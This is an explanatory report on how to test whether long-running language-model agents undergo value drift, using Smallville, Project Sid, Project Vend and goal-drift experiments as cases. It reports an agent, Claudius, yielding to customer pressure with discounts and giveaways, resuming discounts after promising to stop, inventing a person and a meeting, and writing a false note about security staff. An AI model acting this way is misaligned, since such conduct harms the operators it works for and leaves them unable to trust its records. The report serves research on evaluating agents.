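# What long-running AI agent deployments of 2023 to 2026 can and cannot show about value drift

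## What a claim of value drift says and what it takes to test one

A language-model agent is a language model plus the software that lets it act, for example by sending messages, calling tools, spending money or moving a character around a map. Since 2023, researchers and companies have left such agents running for days or months in simulated towns, shared online villages and real shops. Examples include Project Vend, in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small shop, and Emergence World, a set of simulated towns that ran for fifteen days in 2026. Operators have often reported that the agents behaved differently at the end than at the start. This may be a sign that the agents' values drifted, but it isn't enough to show that they did.

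A claim of value drift is much stronger than an observation that behavior changed. Behavior change is any difference over time in what an agent does, whatever the cause. Value drift is a lasting change in what an agent is disposed to choose when the situation stays the same. For example, a shop assistant who sells more umbrellas in November because it rains more has changed behavior without any drift in values.

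### The parts of a long-running agent, and where change gets in

A long-running agent is built around a model, a network whose weights (the numbers learned in training) normally stay fixed after release. On each call, the model receives text, called the context, and returns more text. It keeps nothing between calls. Software called the scaffold supplies prompts, tools and memory and runs the model in a loop. The memory store holds the notes, diaries and summaries that the agent writes and later reads back, and it persists when the scaffold clears the context. The agent also works in an environment that responds to its actions, where customers haggle, suppliers raise prices and other agents send messages.

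On each turn of the loop, the scaffold assembles a context from the standing instructions, recent events and whichever notes look relevant. The model produces an action, and the scaffold carries it out. The agent may then write a note about what happened, which the scaffold may include in a later context. So an agent can behave differently in week four than in week one even though its weights haven't changed.

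Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, write the agent's policy in a form that comes to

π(a | o, M; θ)

This is the probability of action *a*, given what the agent observes, *o*, and the state of its memory, *M*, with θ standing for the model's weights. Change can enter at several points:

- Memory changes as the agent writes to it. Lam and colleagues describe agents that gradually distort facts by summarizing them again and again, and agents that keep reinforcing a poor routine.
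- The weights change if the operator swaps in a newer model or trains the existing one further.
- The situation changes with the season, the customers and the other agents.
- The scaffold decides what text reaches the model at all, so a prompt edit, a new tool or a different setting can change behavior overnight. Some scaffolds also let the agent edit its own character file, a route that Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, treats as a layer of its own.
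- The formula gives a probability, so two identical agents in identical situations can part ways by chance.

Changes to the scaffold are easy to underrate. In March and April 2026 users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that Claude had got worse. InfoQ (2026) described an independent audit by Stella Laurenzo, who went through 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls and found a shift from researching first to editing first. Someone with those logs could reasonably have thought that the agent's priorities had changed. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the product: a lower default for reasoning effort, a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had sat idle for over an hour, and a line in the system prompt that capped the length of replies. The company found that direct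 access to the model, through its API, was unaffected. (InfoQ cautions that the company's account does not verify every claim in the audit.)

The three changes reached different users on different dates, and one coincided with the launch of a new model. Together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline, which Anthropic at first had trouble distinguishing from normal variation in user feedback. But unlike someone who has only an agent's transcripts, Anthropic had its own release history and could delete prompt lines one at a time to measure the effect.

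### Aged agent minus fresh copy

The definition of value drift asks for a subtraction. Take an agent that has run for *T* days and has the memory M_T. Take also a fresh copy, which is the same model and scaffold with an empty memory store, M_0. Put both in the same situation *o*. For any choice *a*, the difference is

D(a, o) = π(a | o, M_T; θ) − π(a | o, M_0; θ)

If an aged shopkeeper grants a particular discount request 35 percent of the time and a fresh copy grants it 20 percent of the time, *D* is 0.15 for that request. The tester can't estimate these probabilities from a single reply, so each copy has to receive the request many times. The difference also has to persist after the scaffold has cleared the context, and still be present some days later.

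Arike, Donoway and colleagues built roughly this kind of score in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*. Their agents managed a simulated stock portfolio with a goal from the system prompt, such as minimizing emissions. In some runs, the agent then received emails and news articles that pushed it toward profit. In others, it first pursued profit as an interim goal and then had to switch back. The score is the share of its budget that an agent puts into goal-aligned stocks in an undisturbed baseline run, minus the share in the disturbed run. If the shares are 80 and 60 percent, the score is 0.2. The researchers averaged scores over 20 random seeds. Before averaging, they set any movement toward the goal to zero, so random differences between paired runs can only raise the average. Those differences cannot have been large everywhere, though, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored exactly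 zero on this measure in all 240 of its goal-switching runs.

Other models drifted more the longer they had pursued the interim goal. Arike and colleagues then cleared the context at the moment of the switch, leaving the portfolio and instructions in place, and the upward trend disappeared. The change came from the model imitating the long run of earlier actions in its context, so it was temporary and not value drift, however high the score. An agent that had recorded the habit in a notebook might have kept it after the context was cleared.

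An aged agent differs from a fresh copy in what it knows as well as in what it prefers. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), agents with frozen weights used feedback from earlier trials to learn and store rules that tied a customer's observable behavior to a response. Mistral Large succeeded on a single trial 2.6 times as often when it kept its feedback as when it discarded it, and Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded 1.6 times as often. *D* would be large for these agents too, but hardly anyone would call that a change of values. The tester can narrow the gap in knowledge by writing the relevant facts into the test situation, so that both copies know what the stock cost and whether the customer has come before.

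This does not work completely, because some beliefs change how an agent applies a goal it still has. Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, describes an agent that concludes that "people" includes some animals or AIs and stores that conclusion. Its commitment to helping people would keep the same wording but apply to different beings. Whether this counts as learning or value drift is a judgment call, and it seems more useful to report which note changed which choice.

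### A shopkeeper in week four

Suppose an agent runs a snack shop. Its instructions allow discounts of up to 10 percent for a good reason. It grants 10 discounts in week one and 20 in week four. At least nine explanations other than value drift could account for the increase, and each predicts something different.

| What happened by week four | What a test would then show |
|---|---|
| More customers asked | The number of discounts rises and the share of requests granted does not |
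| Customers had better reasons, or stock was close to its date | A fresh copy grants the week-four requests just as often; the aged agent still treats week-one requests as it did in week one |
| The operator edited the prompt or added a discount tool | Discounts jump on the day of the edit, and a fresh copy with the new setup grants them too |
| The operator swapped the model | Discounts jump on the day of the swap; the old model with the same notes does not follow |
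| The agent lost track of the 10 percent rule | Restating the rule brings the discounts straight back down |
| One wheedling customer filled the context for an afternoon | The excess disappears once the scaffold clears the context |
| A marketing agent kept urging discounts | The excess stops when the messages stop |
| The agent learned that regulars come back after a discount | A fresh copy with that fact in its prompt grants the same discounts |
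| Chance | Repeats of the whole run go down about as often as up |
| Value drift | On identical requests, with rules and facts restated and the context clear, the aged agent grants more than a fresh copy; it does so again a week later, and in most repeats of the run |

Several rows of the table can apply at once, and one can turn into another. The marketing agent's messages are outside pressure while they keep arriving. If the shopkeeper writes "generosity is what this shop stands for" into its notes and keeps discounting after the messages stop, the pressure has caused value drift.

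The table also simplifies what it means to lose track of a rule. The text of the rule may have dropped out of the context, or it may still be there while the agent acts on an older version. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) uses the term state drift for cases where the current fact or constraint is present but the agent acts on a stale or incomplete one. It counts a failure as state drift only after ruling out related explanations, such as that the agent considered the current value but reasoned badly. A shopkeeper agent that still offers a 10 percent discount after the operator has cut the limit to 5 percent may look generous when it is only applying the old limit.

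### What each comparison rules out

A frozen control is a copy of the agent that faces the same situations but whose memory cannot change. The tester locks its memory as it stood on day one and runs it alongside the real agent for the four weeks. Exam season, a prompt edit or a new model reaches both copies and should affect both. If their behavior diverges, the accumulated memory is the likely cause, and the date of the divergence suggests which notes to read. A fresh copy made at the end takes far fewer resources but doesn't show when the divergence began. A frozen control is hard to arrange in a live shop, since two shopkeepers cannot sell the same last can of cola to the same customer. The tester can replay recorded requests instead, but then the customers no longer react to what the shopkeeper does.

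Adding any few thousand words to the context might shift a model's choices somewhat, so a gap that comes from memory need not come from the content of the memories. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) therefore compares agents that have biased memories with agents that have neutral ones. It measures how often important settings in the agents' tool calls flip toward a worse value, and defines drift as Δ = r_b − r_n, the rate with biased memories minus the rate with neutral ones. The rate was higher with biased memories in every model tested. *DriftGuard* (2026) tests a single memory by comparing two branches of a run that differ only in that memory. It scores the change in action separately from the change in outcome, since a different plan may do no harm.

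Tallam's experiments show how much a test of value drift depends on having the right comparison. In the first, Tallam gave an agent an edited self-description that favored quick, decisive answers, let it accumulate memories under that description, and then restored the original text. A second model scored the agent's decisiveness at 2.0 in the control condition, 7.0 after the edit and the memories, and 5.4 after the restoration. So (5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0), or 68 percent of the shift, remained. It looks as if memory carried the new disposition forward.

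A follow-up pilot makes this harder to interpret. Its memory was a fixed set of 50 generic technical questions and answers, the same whichever self-description the agent had. After the text was restored, the agent's answers were still about as far from the control answers as those of an agent with the edit alone. That distance can hardly be left over from the edit. Tallam concedes that any disturbance of the context might produce it, and that the pilot never tested restoring the text and clearing the memory together. The pilot also compared each control answer with itself, so the control's drift was always zero, while ordinary variation between runs counted as drift in every other condition.

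That variation can be large. In the single-turn tests of *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), the share of distinct outputs among repeated answers reached 1.0 at temperature 0.7 and went as low as 0.09 at temperature 0. Temperature controls how randomly the model samples its words. These figures overstate how much choices vary, because differently worded answers often express the same decision, but they show why a tester has to measure the variation first. The procedure in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) is to run the system repeatedly on one task with the model version, configuration, tools and initial memory fixed, and to treat the spread of results as the baseline.

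For a deployment that lasts weeks, a replicate is an independent repeat of the entire run under the same conditions. A hundred requests in one shop count as one replicate, because every decision draws on the same notes, and one odd note in week two can affect every later decision. Ten agents who live in one town and talk to each other are also one replicate. To find the equivalent number of independent observations, statisticians divide the number of observations by a design effect, 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where *m* is the number of observations per cluster and the ICC, or intraclass correlation, is the degree to which observations in a cluster resemble each other. In Tallam's pilot this reduced 30 observations to the equivalent of 18 to 27. In the snack shop, an ICC of only 0.05 would reduce 100 requests to about 17. Even with this correction, nobody can estimate the variation between runs from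 a single run.

The tester also needs to define and score the behavior the same way at every time point, and the behavior needs the same opportunity to occur each time. If "discount" means a price cut in week one but also includes free samples in week four, the trend is an artifact of the changed definition. Automated judges are a particular hazard. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*, two passes of judging agreed at a kappa of 0.67 on one benchmark, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, but a judge from a different model family agreed at only 0.37. Changing the judge halfway through a deployment could therefore produce a trend by itself, as could an unannounced update to a commercial model used for measurement. Tallam notes that the pilot's embedding model, which turns texts into numbers so that the distance between them can be computed,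 has no fixed, dated version.

The most common mistake is to ignore exposure, which is the number of actions, requests or agent-days in which a behavior could have occurred. A count of that behavior means little without its exposure.

| | Discount requests | Discounts granted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week one | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| Week four | 100 | 20 | 20% |

The count has doubled, but the shopkeeper grants the same share of requests as before. Had it granted 30 requests in week four, the rate would have risen to 30 percent. Even then, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six if the requests were independent, which they are not.

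In a run with several agents, the rate can also change through attrition, the loss of agents by death in the simulation or by removal. If five strict shops grant 10 percent of requests and five lenient ones grant 30 percent, the average is 20 percent. If the strict shops then lose their customers and close, the average rises to 30 percent, even though no shopkeeper has become more lenient.

### Whether values belong to the model or to the system

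Even if the shopkeeper passes every one of these tests, one can still deny that its values have changed. The weights θ are the same as on day one, and only *M* has changed. Had the model read the week-four notes on day one, it would have given the week-four discounts. On this view, the deployment revealed a disposition the model had all along, to be generous when its notes describe many grateful customers. Tallam reaches the same point from the technical side. Commercial models keep no state between calls, so the deployment leaves no trace in the model to look for. An agent with its original self-description and an emptied memory sends the model exactly the same input as the control did.

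On this view, only a change in how an agent responds to identical inputs, including any notes, counts as value drift. Such a change requires new weights, for example because an operator trains the model on its own experience during the deployment. A deployment with fixed weights therefore could not show value drift, whatever its agents did.

The opposing view considers the model, the scaffold and the notes together, because that is what customers and operators deal with. Herd holds that an agent's working alignment can change as it accumulates beliefs, even if the language model inside it is stateless, and compares this with a child who becomes a vegetarian after learning that meat comes from killing animals. Few people would insist that only the child's inputs had changed. The analogy is imperfect because an operator can empty a memory store in a second, but nobody can restore the child's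 earlier state of mind. In *Learning on the Job*, a store kept its value when a different model read it. This can be taken as evidence that the change is in the store, but one can equally argue that the store has no values of its own, just as a letter that persuades two readers has none.

Evaluators also have to specify which system they are judging. If it is one agent with its notes, a lasting difference between the aged agent and a fresh copy is value drift. If it is a whole town, shared rules, customs and the mix of surviving agents also count. Everyone in the town could come to offer discounts because everyone else does, even though each agent, tested alone, would still choose as a fresh copy does. The closing of the strict shops would also count as drift in the town, though not in any shopkeeper, because it changed which agents remained.

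Asking the agent what it is does not help, because training can change the answer. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, found no natural, unique boundary to what a model's "I" refers to, but they could install one. They trained five open-weight models on 1,200 short dialogues for each of several self-conceptions, and then told each model about an identical deployment running elsewhere. Before training, fewer than 1 percent of answers accepted that deployment as the model itself. The share rose to 83 percent when models were trained to identify with their preferences, and fell to zero when they were trained to identify with the running process. Another candidate for what carries the values is the character that the network plays. Anthropic calls its account of this character the persona selection model, and leaves open whether there are sources of agency outside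 the Assistant persona.

The measured difference between an aged agent and a fresh copy is the same on either view, but the repair may differ. The operator can edit the notes if the fault lies in what the shopkeeper has written down. But if the fault lies in how readily the model follows such notes, the next shopkeeper that starts with no notes will probably drift the same way, so the model itself needs to change.

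## Simulated towns, 2023–2024: Smallville and Project Sid

In 2023, researchers at Stanford and Google placed 25 language-model agents in a simulated small town called Smallville and let them run for two game days. A year later, in Project Sid, the company Altera put groups of agents into the video game Minecraft, in one case more than a thousand of them. Its runs lasted from 20 minutes to a little over four hours. Smallville ran on GPT-3.5 and Project Sid mainly on GPT-4o, and newer models have long since replaced both. The projects are still useful because they show in detail how an agent's past affects its later choices. Both had comparison conditions, but neither compared an agent that had been running for a while with a fresh copy of it.

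### How a Smallville agent remembers

In *Generative Agents* (2023), Park, Morris and colleagues wrote one paragraph about each resident and stored every phrase as a separate memory. The agent John Lin, for example, starts with memories of keeping a pharmacy, loving to help people and discussing local politics with a colleague. From then on, the scaffold records whatever each agent does or notices in a list called the memory stream. Each record is a plain English sentence with the times it was created and last retrieved.

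The stream soon becomes too long to fit into a prompt, so the scaffold has to choose. Before each decision it gives every record three scores:

- Recency falls by a factor of 0.995 for each game hour since the last retrieval.
- Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the model gives when the record is new. Cleaning a room got a 2, and asking a crush out on a date got an 8.
- Relevance is the similarity between the record and the current situation, which the scaffold computes from embeddings of the two texts.

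Smallville's retrieval system rescales each record's recency, importance and relevance scores to run from 0 to 1, adds them with equal weight, and puts the top records into the prompt. Retrieving a record also resets its recency, so a memory that comes up often stays easy to retrieve. This could entrench an agent's early preoccupation, although nobody measured that effect in Smallville.

The agent reflected when the importance ratings of recent events added up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a game day. The scaffold gave the model the 100 latest records and asked for three questions that those records could answer. It then retrieved memories for each question and asked the model for five insights, each citing the records behind it. For instance, the model concluded that the agent Klaus Mueller was dedicated to research on gentrification, based on records of him reading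 and writing. The scaffold added the insights to the memory stream, so later reflections could build on earlier ones. It also added the agent's plans for the day.

The scaffold also wrote a short description of each agent's character, occupation and feelings about its recent progress, and used it in many of the prompts. It rebuilt this description at regular intervals from the memories it retrieved, and added the agent's name, age and traits. This seems to be the design's most direct route to value drift. The record of a conversation feeds into a reflection, which influences the description and, through it, the agent's later choices. This process doesn't depend on a long context, so a change that arose this way could last.

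### What the ablation compared

At the end of the two days, Park and colleagues interviewed the agents with 25 questions about themselves, their memories, plans, reactions to surprises and reflections on other agents. Four versions of each agent answered, some with parts removed to find out what those parts contributed, a method called ablation. A crowdworker who had watched a replay of the agent's life also answered in its voice. Then 100 evaluators, who could look through the agent's memory stream, ranked the five sets of answers by how believable they were. The researchers converted the ranks into ratings with TrueSkill, a system for rating players of online games.

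| Who answered | TrueSkill rating |
|---|---|
| Full agent | 29.89 |
| Agent without reflections | 26.88 |
| Agent without reflections or plans | 25.64 |
| Crowdworker | 22.95 |
| Agent without observations, reflections or plans | 21.21 |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one between the two lowest-rated conditions. Park and colleagues put the gap between the full agent and the most reduced one at eight standard deviations. That figure makes the gap sound larger than it is, because TrueSkill's standard deviation measures uncertainty about a rating and shrinks with more votes. Still, the order of the conditions is decent evidence that each kind of memory made the answers more believable.

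The ablation gives no evidence about whether values moved, because every version of the agent answered at the same moment and from the same history. The reduced agents never lived through the two days, but drew on the full agent's memories, minus the kinds of record that their condition excluded. Park and colleagues chose this design because simulating each version separately would have sent the towns down different paths and made the answers hard to compare. That is sensible for an ablation, but a drift control needs two copies with the same architecture and different amounts of accumulated experience.

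Suppose the full agent says in 80 percent of interviews that it would rather host a poetry reading than a dance, and the agent without reflections says so in 50 percent. Reflection then raises the rate by 30 percentage points. But the ablation would give the same result whether the full agent had started at 80 percent on the first morning, in which case nothing has drifted, or at 20 percent.

The version with no access to the memory stream comes closest to a fresh copy, but a fresh copy keeps its starting paragraph and can still retrieve, reflect and plan. The starting paragraph was stored in the memory stream, so the version without access may have lost much of its original character along with its experience.

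Believability is also the wrong measure of value drift, because a drifted agent could score as well as a stable one, or better. If two days of conversation had turned a cafe worker into a lover of literature, an evaluator who could read those conversations would probably find the new enthusiasm believable. Much of the field has the same problem. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025) reviewed 35 papers on simulations of this kind and found that 15 relied solely on subjective judgments for validation, while 22 used them as their only primary technique. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) adds that researchers tend to treat a convincing agent as validation of the whole simulation.

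### What changed in two days

Some of Smallville's measures compare the agents at the start with the same agents two days later. At the start, only the agent Sam Moore knew of its own candidacy for mayor, and only the agent Isabella Rodriguez knew of the Valentine's Day party it was meant to organize. Two days later, 8 of the 25 agents knew about the candidacy and 13 knew about the party. Park and colleagues checked each agent's claim to know by finding the conversation in its memory stream where it had heard the news. The share of possible pairs of agents who knew of each other rose from 0.167 to 0.74, or from about 50 of 300 pairs to 222. These are all changes in what the agents knew. They show that the memory system works, and a fresh copy of an agent would be expected to lack this knowledge.

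The discussion of errors contains the observations that look more like value drift. Other agents kept suggesting things for Isabella's party, including a Shakespeare reading and a professional networking event. Isabella rarely turned one down, even though they did not fit its interests. According to Park and colleagues, other agents' interests shaped Isabella's own over time. When asked whether it liked English literature, Isabella said it was very interested.

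A fresh copy of Isabella might well have said yes to that question, but nobody asked one. Park and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, made the agents too cooperative. GPT-3.5 had gone through that training before the simulation began. If Park and colleagues are right, Isabella was just as agreeable on the first day and had simply received fewer suggestions.

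A tester could separate these possibilities by asking both copies about literature and about a subject nobody in town had raised, such as geology. If the aged Isabella is more enthusiastic than the fresh one about both, the agent has become more agreeable in general. If she is more enthusiastic only about literature, the conversations probably caused the change. The tester would also want to observe what the agent chooses to do, for example with a free evening, because Smallville's agents did not reliably do what they said. Of the twelve agents Isabella invited to her party, seven stayed away. Three of those cited a conflicting commitment, but the other four said they were interested and then made no plan to go.

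Klaus Mueller's interview shows how much an agent's answers can depend on the wording of a question. When the researchers asked about its interests, the agent named writing, and research on gentrification. When they asked what inspired it most at the moment, it named local politics, the development of medicines, mathematical patterns in nature and two neighbors' enthusiasm for art. Some of this seems to come from other residents, but the agent gave both answers after the same two days. If someone had asked the first question at the start and the second at the end, the difference would have looked like drift.

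The choice of where to eat lunch is an easier case. Many agents went to the cafe at first, and some switched to a nearby bar after learning that it existed, although the designers had meant the bar for evenings. The scaffold prompts the model to choose a suitable location for each activity from a list of places the agent knows, which grows as the agent explores. An agent that has never come across the bar cannot choose it, so an agent that switched should be compared with a fresh copy that has the bar on its list.

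### Project Sid's taxes and constitution

The Minecraft agents in *Project Sid* (2024) had a more elaborate design than Smallville's. About ten modules, for things such as memory, goals, speech and social awareness, ran side by side, and a central controller made the main decisions from a condensed version of what they produced. The experiment closest to a test of drift concerned taxes. It put 25 ordinary agents in a world with a constitution that set a tax of 20 percent. Three more agents, the influencers, campaigned either for or against taxation, and another one managed elections. A run lasted 1,200 seconds:

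- In the first 600 seconds there were five tax seasons, in which agents received a signal to put part of their inventory into a community chest.
- At 300 seconds the agents gave their opinions on the constitution. The election manager then turned these into amendments, and at 420 seconds the agents voted.
- At 600 seconds every agent received the amended constitution, and five more tax seasons followed.

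Before the change, agents paid about 20 percent whichever way the influencers campaigned. Afterwards they paid according to the new law. In one run with anti-tax influencers, the amended constitution lowered the rate to between 5 and 10 percent, and average payments fell to 9 percent. With pro-tax influencers, payments went up.

Altera ran three versions of the experiment. In the main one, agents could amend the constitution. In the second, the constitution stayed fixed however they voted. In the third, agents could amend it but lacked their social, goal and grounding modules. Each version was run four times with pro-tax influencers and four times with anti-tax influencers, for 24 runs in total. When comparing versions, Altera calculated uncertainty across the four simulations rather than treating the 25 agents in each world as independent cases. In this respect, the design is better than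 that of many later and longer deployments.

Payments stayed the same when the constitution was frozen, so the change in payments under the amended constitution came from the new text and not from the passage of ten minutes. But a fresh copy of an agent with the amended constitution in its prompt would probably pay about as much as the original agent, so the change is not value drift.

The frozen constitution fixed only the law. The agents went on talking, remembering and listening to influencers, so their values could have changed in these runs too. After twenty minutes of campaigning for or against taxes, agents under the unchanged law paid what they had paid before. Altera did not pursue this, but it is weak evidence against drift in the agents' willingness to pay. It is weak because the constitution specified how much to pay, so an agent that had come to resent taxes could still have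 complied.

Their opinions are harder to interpret. Feedback and votes leaned toward the influencers' side, but there were no runs without influencers, so it is unclear how much the influencers shifted either group. The prompts also had some influence. One asked each agent what should change in the constitution and what it felt limited by. An anti-tax influencer's character description said the rate should be around 5 to 10 percent, the range the amended law adopted in the anti-tax run above. No one removed the influencers to check whether the opinions lasted.

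In the stripped-down version, payments rose after the amendment under both kinds of influencer. Altera takes this to mean that influence needs the missing modules to spread. That may be right, but Altera removed three groups of modules at once, and the comparison does not explain why payments rose. An observer who saw only these runs might have reported that the agents were becoming more public-spirited.

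Altera's other experiments have similar gaps. In groups of 30, agents settled into roles such as farmer or guard and mostly kept them for the whole 20 minutes. But the prompt told each agent to keep its current subgoal until it had accomplished it, so some of the stability came from the scaffold. In a single run of two and a half hours with 500 agents, 20 priests of a parody religion, Pastafarianism, tried to convert the rest. Altera counted an agent as a direct convert once it had said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster", and as an indirect convert once it had said "pasta" or "spaghetti". The number of converts rose steadily, but agents could move up this scale and not down, so the number was bound to rise if they kept talking. An agent that mentioned the religion in order to decline it would also have counted as a convert.

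### Hours and weeks

Shaastra's *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026) gives Smallville's running time as 48 hours, compared with two weeks for the later Emergence World. But clock time is a crude measure. Project Sid's agents reconsidered their social goals every 5 to 10 seconds, so a 20-minute run gave each of them 120 to 240 chances to change those goals. If drift depends on the number of updates, a short run of agents that update often could reveal something about it.

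Smallville's agents had far fewer such occasions. At two or three reflections a day, each went through perhaps four to six in the whole run, which leaves little room for reflections to build on each other. The retrieval formula would also behave differently over a longer period. In a two-day run, a memory from the halfway point that has not been retrieved since gets a recency score of about 0.47 out of 1 after rescaling, compared with about 0.16 in a four-week run. Early experience would therefore drop out of the prompts much more sharply. The phrases of the starting paragraph are the oldest memories, so they would be among the first to drop out unless the regular self-descriptions kept retrieving them. A two-day run is too short to show which of these effects would be stronger.

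There is some reason to expect change over longer periods. *Benchmarking Psychological Dynamics in Generative Agents* (2026) cites analyses in which simulated personas became more average and more alike as their contexts grew longer. Isabella's and Klaus's borrowed interests would fit that pattern, but ordinary politeness could also explain them.

### What saved memories could still test

Smallville's design makes it unusually easy to restore an agent's earlier memory. Every record carries its time of creation, so a tester can delete everything created after a given hour. (The recency scores would be approximate, because each retrieval overwrites the time of the last one.) Reflections cite the records behind them, so a tester could also delete every conversation about literature along with the conclusions the model drew from it. The tester could then interview three versions of Isabella: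 a fresh copy with only the starting paragraph, the aged agent, and the aged agent without the literary conversations. If only the second prefers a poetry reading to a dance, the conversations are the likely cause.

The interviews should leave no trace in the agents' memories. *SPASM* (2026), a method for generating long dialogues between simulated characters, does this by asking the model a fixed set of questions in a separate call before each turn. It then uses embeddings to measure how far the answers are from those given at the start, but for Isabella, counting choices would be better. The self-descriptions the scaffold rebuilt along the way would also be worth reading in order. *MicroVerse* (2026) similarly tracks agents' stated identities over time, and notes that earlier social simulations mainly measured behavior or aggregate outcomes.

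Such a rerun has to use the same model for all three copies. A rerun with a newer model in place of GPT-3.5 would show how that model responds to Isabella's memories, which is useful but doesn't establish what happened in 2023. The town would still have been simulated only once, so only further runs of the whole simulation could show whether Isabella usually develops a taste for literature. The original run took several days and cost thousands of dollars.

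In Project Sid, the eight runs with a frozen constitution and the full architecture are the best ones to test for value drift, because the law was the same in all of them and only the campaigning differed. If the agents' memories survive, a tester could restart the agents without influencers, clear their working memory, remove the fixed tax rate and ask for voluntary contributions. Agents from the anti-tax runs might then give less than fresh copies, and agents from the pro-tax runs might give more. If the gap lasted through another few hours of play, twenty minutes of campaigning would have produced value drift in the sense used here.

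## Shops run by an AI agent, 2025–2026: Project Vend and Vending-Bench

Smallville and Project Sid ended within hours or days, and their agents dealt mostly with each other. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, began a longer deployment with human customers. For about a month, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, the first phase of what became Project Vend. Andon Labs had already built Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business that a model can run several times from the same start, and in 2026 it opened a real store and café. The real shops have long records, but each ran only once, and Project Vend's operators kept changing the setup. Vending-Bench allows repeated runs with a fixed setup, but it scores money rather than values.

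### Discounts, metal cubes and a blue blazer

The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. Its agent, Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices, searched the web for suppliers and talked to customers over Slack, the office messaging service. The shop's full history was too long for the context window, so Claudius kept notes on things such as its balances and expected cash flow. Andon Labs employees restocked the shelves and, without telling Claudius, also acted as the wholesaler.

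The customers were Anthropic employees, who immediately tried to make Claudius misbehave. According to Anthropic, it refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances. But customers persuaded it to issue numerous discount codes, and many others then used those discounts to lower prices it had already quoted. It also gave some items away, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. When an employee questioned a 25 percent staff discount in a shop where 99 percent of customers were staff, Claudius called this an excellent point. After more discussion it announced a plan to eliminate discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

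Claudius promised to end discounts when an employee objected to them, then gave discounts to later customers who wanted them. A steady disposition to please explains both actions without a change of mind. Anthropic suspects that Claude's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to give in to requests. If so, a fresh copy would probably have been just as easy to persuade, as with Isabella in Smallville. Claudius may also have failed to record the plan in its notes or to look it up, in which case a reminder would have stopped the discounts. Value drift would mean that Claudius became more willing over the month to grant the same kind of request. Anthropic's account does not give the number of requests, so it can't show whether that happened.

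An employee lightheartedly asked Claudius for a tungsten cube. More requests followed, and Claudius was soon selling what it called "specialty metal items", often at prices it had quoted without checking the cost. The shop's net value fell most steeply when Claudius bought a lot of metal cubes to sell for less than it had paid. Drift isn't needed to explain the move into metal either, because customers had started asking for cubes. But if Claudius's notes described metal as one of the shop's specialties, they might have led it to recommend cubes to people who had never mentioned them. To test this, a tester could tell a fresh copy about the past sales, then ask it and the long-running copy what to stock next.

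Customers were also learning how to pressure the agent. Word of the discounts evidently spread, since so many people used them to renegotiate. If customers learn which arguments work and repeat them, the agent will grant more discounts each week even if it never changes.

On the afternoon of March 31, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee called Sarah. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find other restocking services. Overnight it claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the fictional address of the Simpsons. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, and Claudius tried to send a series of emails to Anthropic's security staff. Then it realized that it was April Fools'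 Day. Its notes recorded a meeting that never happened, in which security told it that someone had modified it to believe it was human as a joke. Claudius gave employees this explanation and went back to running the shop.

The episode ended after about a day, so it was not a lasting change. Anthropic says it doesn't know what triggered it or how Claudius recovered, though it mentions that parts of the setup were somewhat deceptive, such as telling Claudius it was using email when it was using Slack. A single event also can't establish a trend. The invented meeting matters more for drift than the blazer does, because a note about the meeting can remain after the context is gone. A tester could delete that note from one copy of the agent, leave it in another, and ask both to meet a customer at the front desk.

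### Phase two changed almost everything

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase that went much better than the first. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. But the operators had made many changes between the phases, and the customers had changed too, so the improvement may not mean that the agent had learned discipline.

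| What changed | Why losses could shrink without any drift |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0, and later 4.5, replaced Sonnet 3.7 | The new weights bring different abilities and dispositions from the first day |
| New instructions required checks on prices and delivery times | Quotes rise because the agent looks up costs first |
| The inventory system always showed what each item had cost | The agent can see when a price would lose money |
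| Payment links let the agent collect money before ordering | Fewer customers leave the shop with unpaid goods |
| A manager agent set targets and ruled on concessions | The shopkeeper has to ask before being generous |
| A second agent took over custom merchandise | Sales shift toward products with other margins |
| New machines opened in San Francisco, New York and London | New customers bring different requests |
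| San Francisco staff tired of pressing for deals | The agent faces fewer hard requests |

Anthropic says there is no clean line between the phases, because it kept altering the design throughout. This makes it impossible to assign the overall gain to any one cause. Suppose that weekly profit *Y* follows

Y_t = a + b·model_t + c·tools_t + d·t + error

where *model* and *tools* are 0 before an upgrade and 1 after it, *t* is the week, and *d* is any steady trend. If the new model and the new tools arrive in the same week, the two variables are identical and the records determine only the sum *b* + *c*. A gain of $300 a week could mean that each upgrade added $150. It could equally mean that the model added $500 and the tools cost $200. The trend *d* is just as ambiguous, since the customers' fatigue and the agent's accumulating notes could both push it in the same direction. A real drift toward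 generosity could even hide beneath better inventory software.

Separating the effects of the model from those of the tools would require testing all four combinations of old and new models and tools under similar conditions. The closest test was when Anthropic handed Claudius to Wall Street Journal reporters, who tried the setups from both phases. The same newsroom dealt with both, but the setups differed in many ways at once, and whichever came second may have faced more practiced customers. Futurism reports that the agent there started with $1,000 and ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live betta fish.

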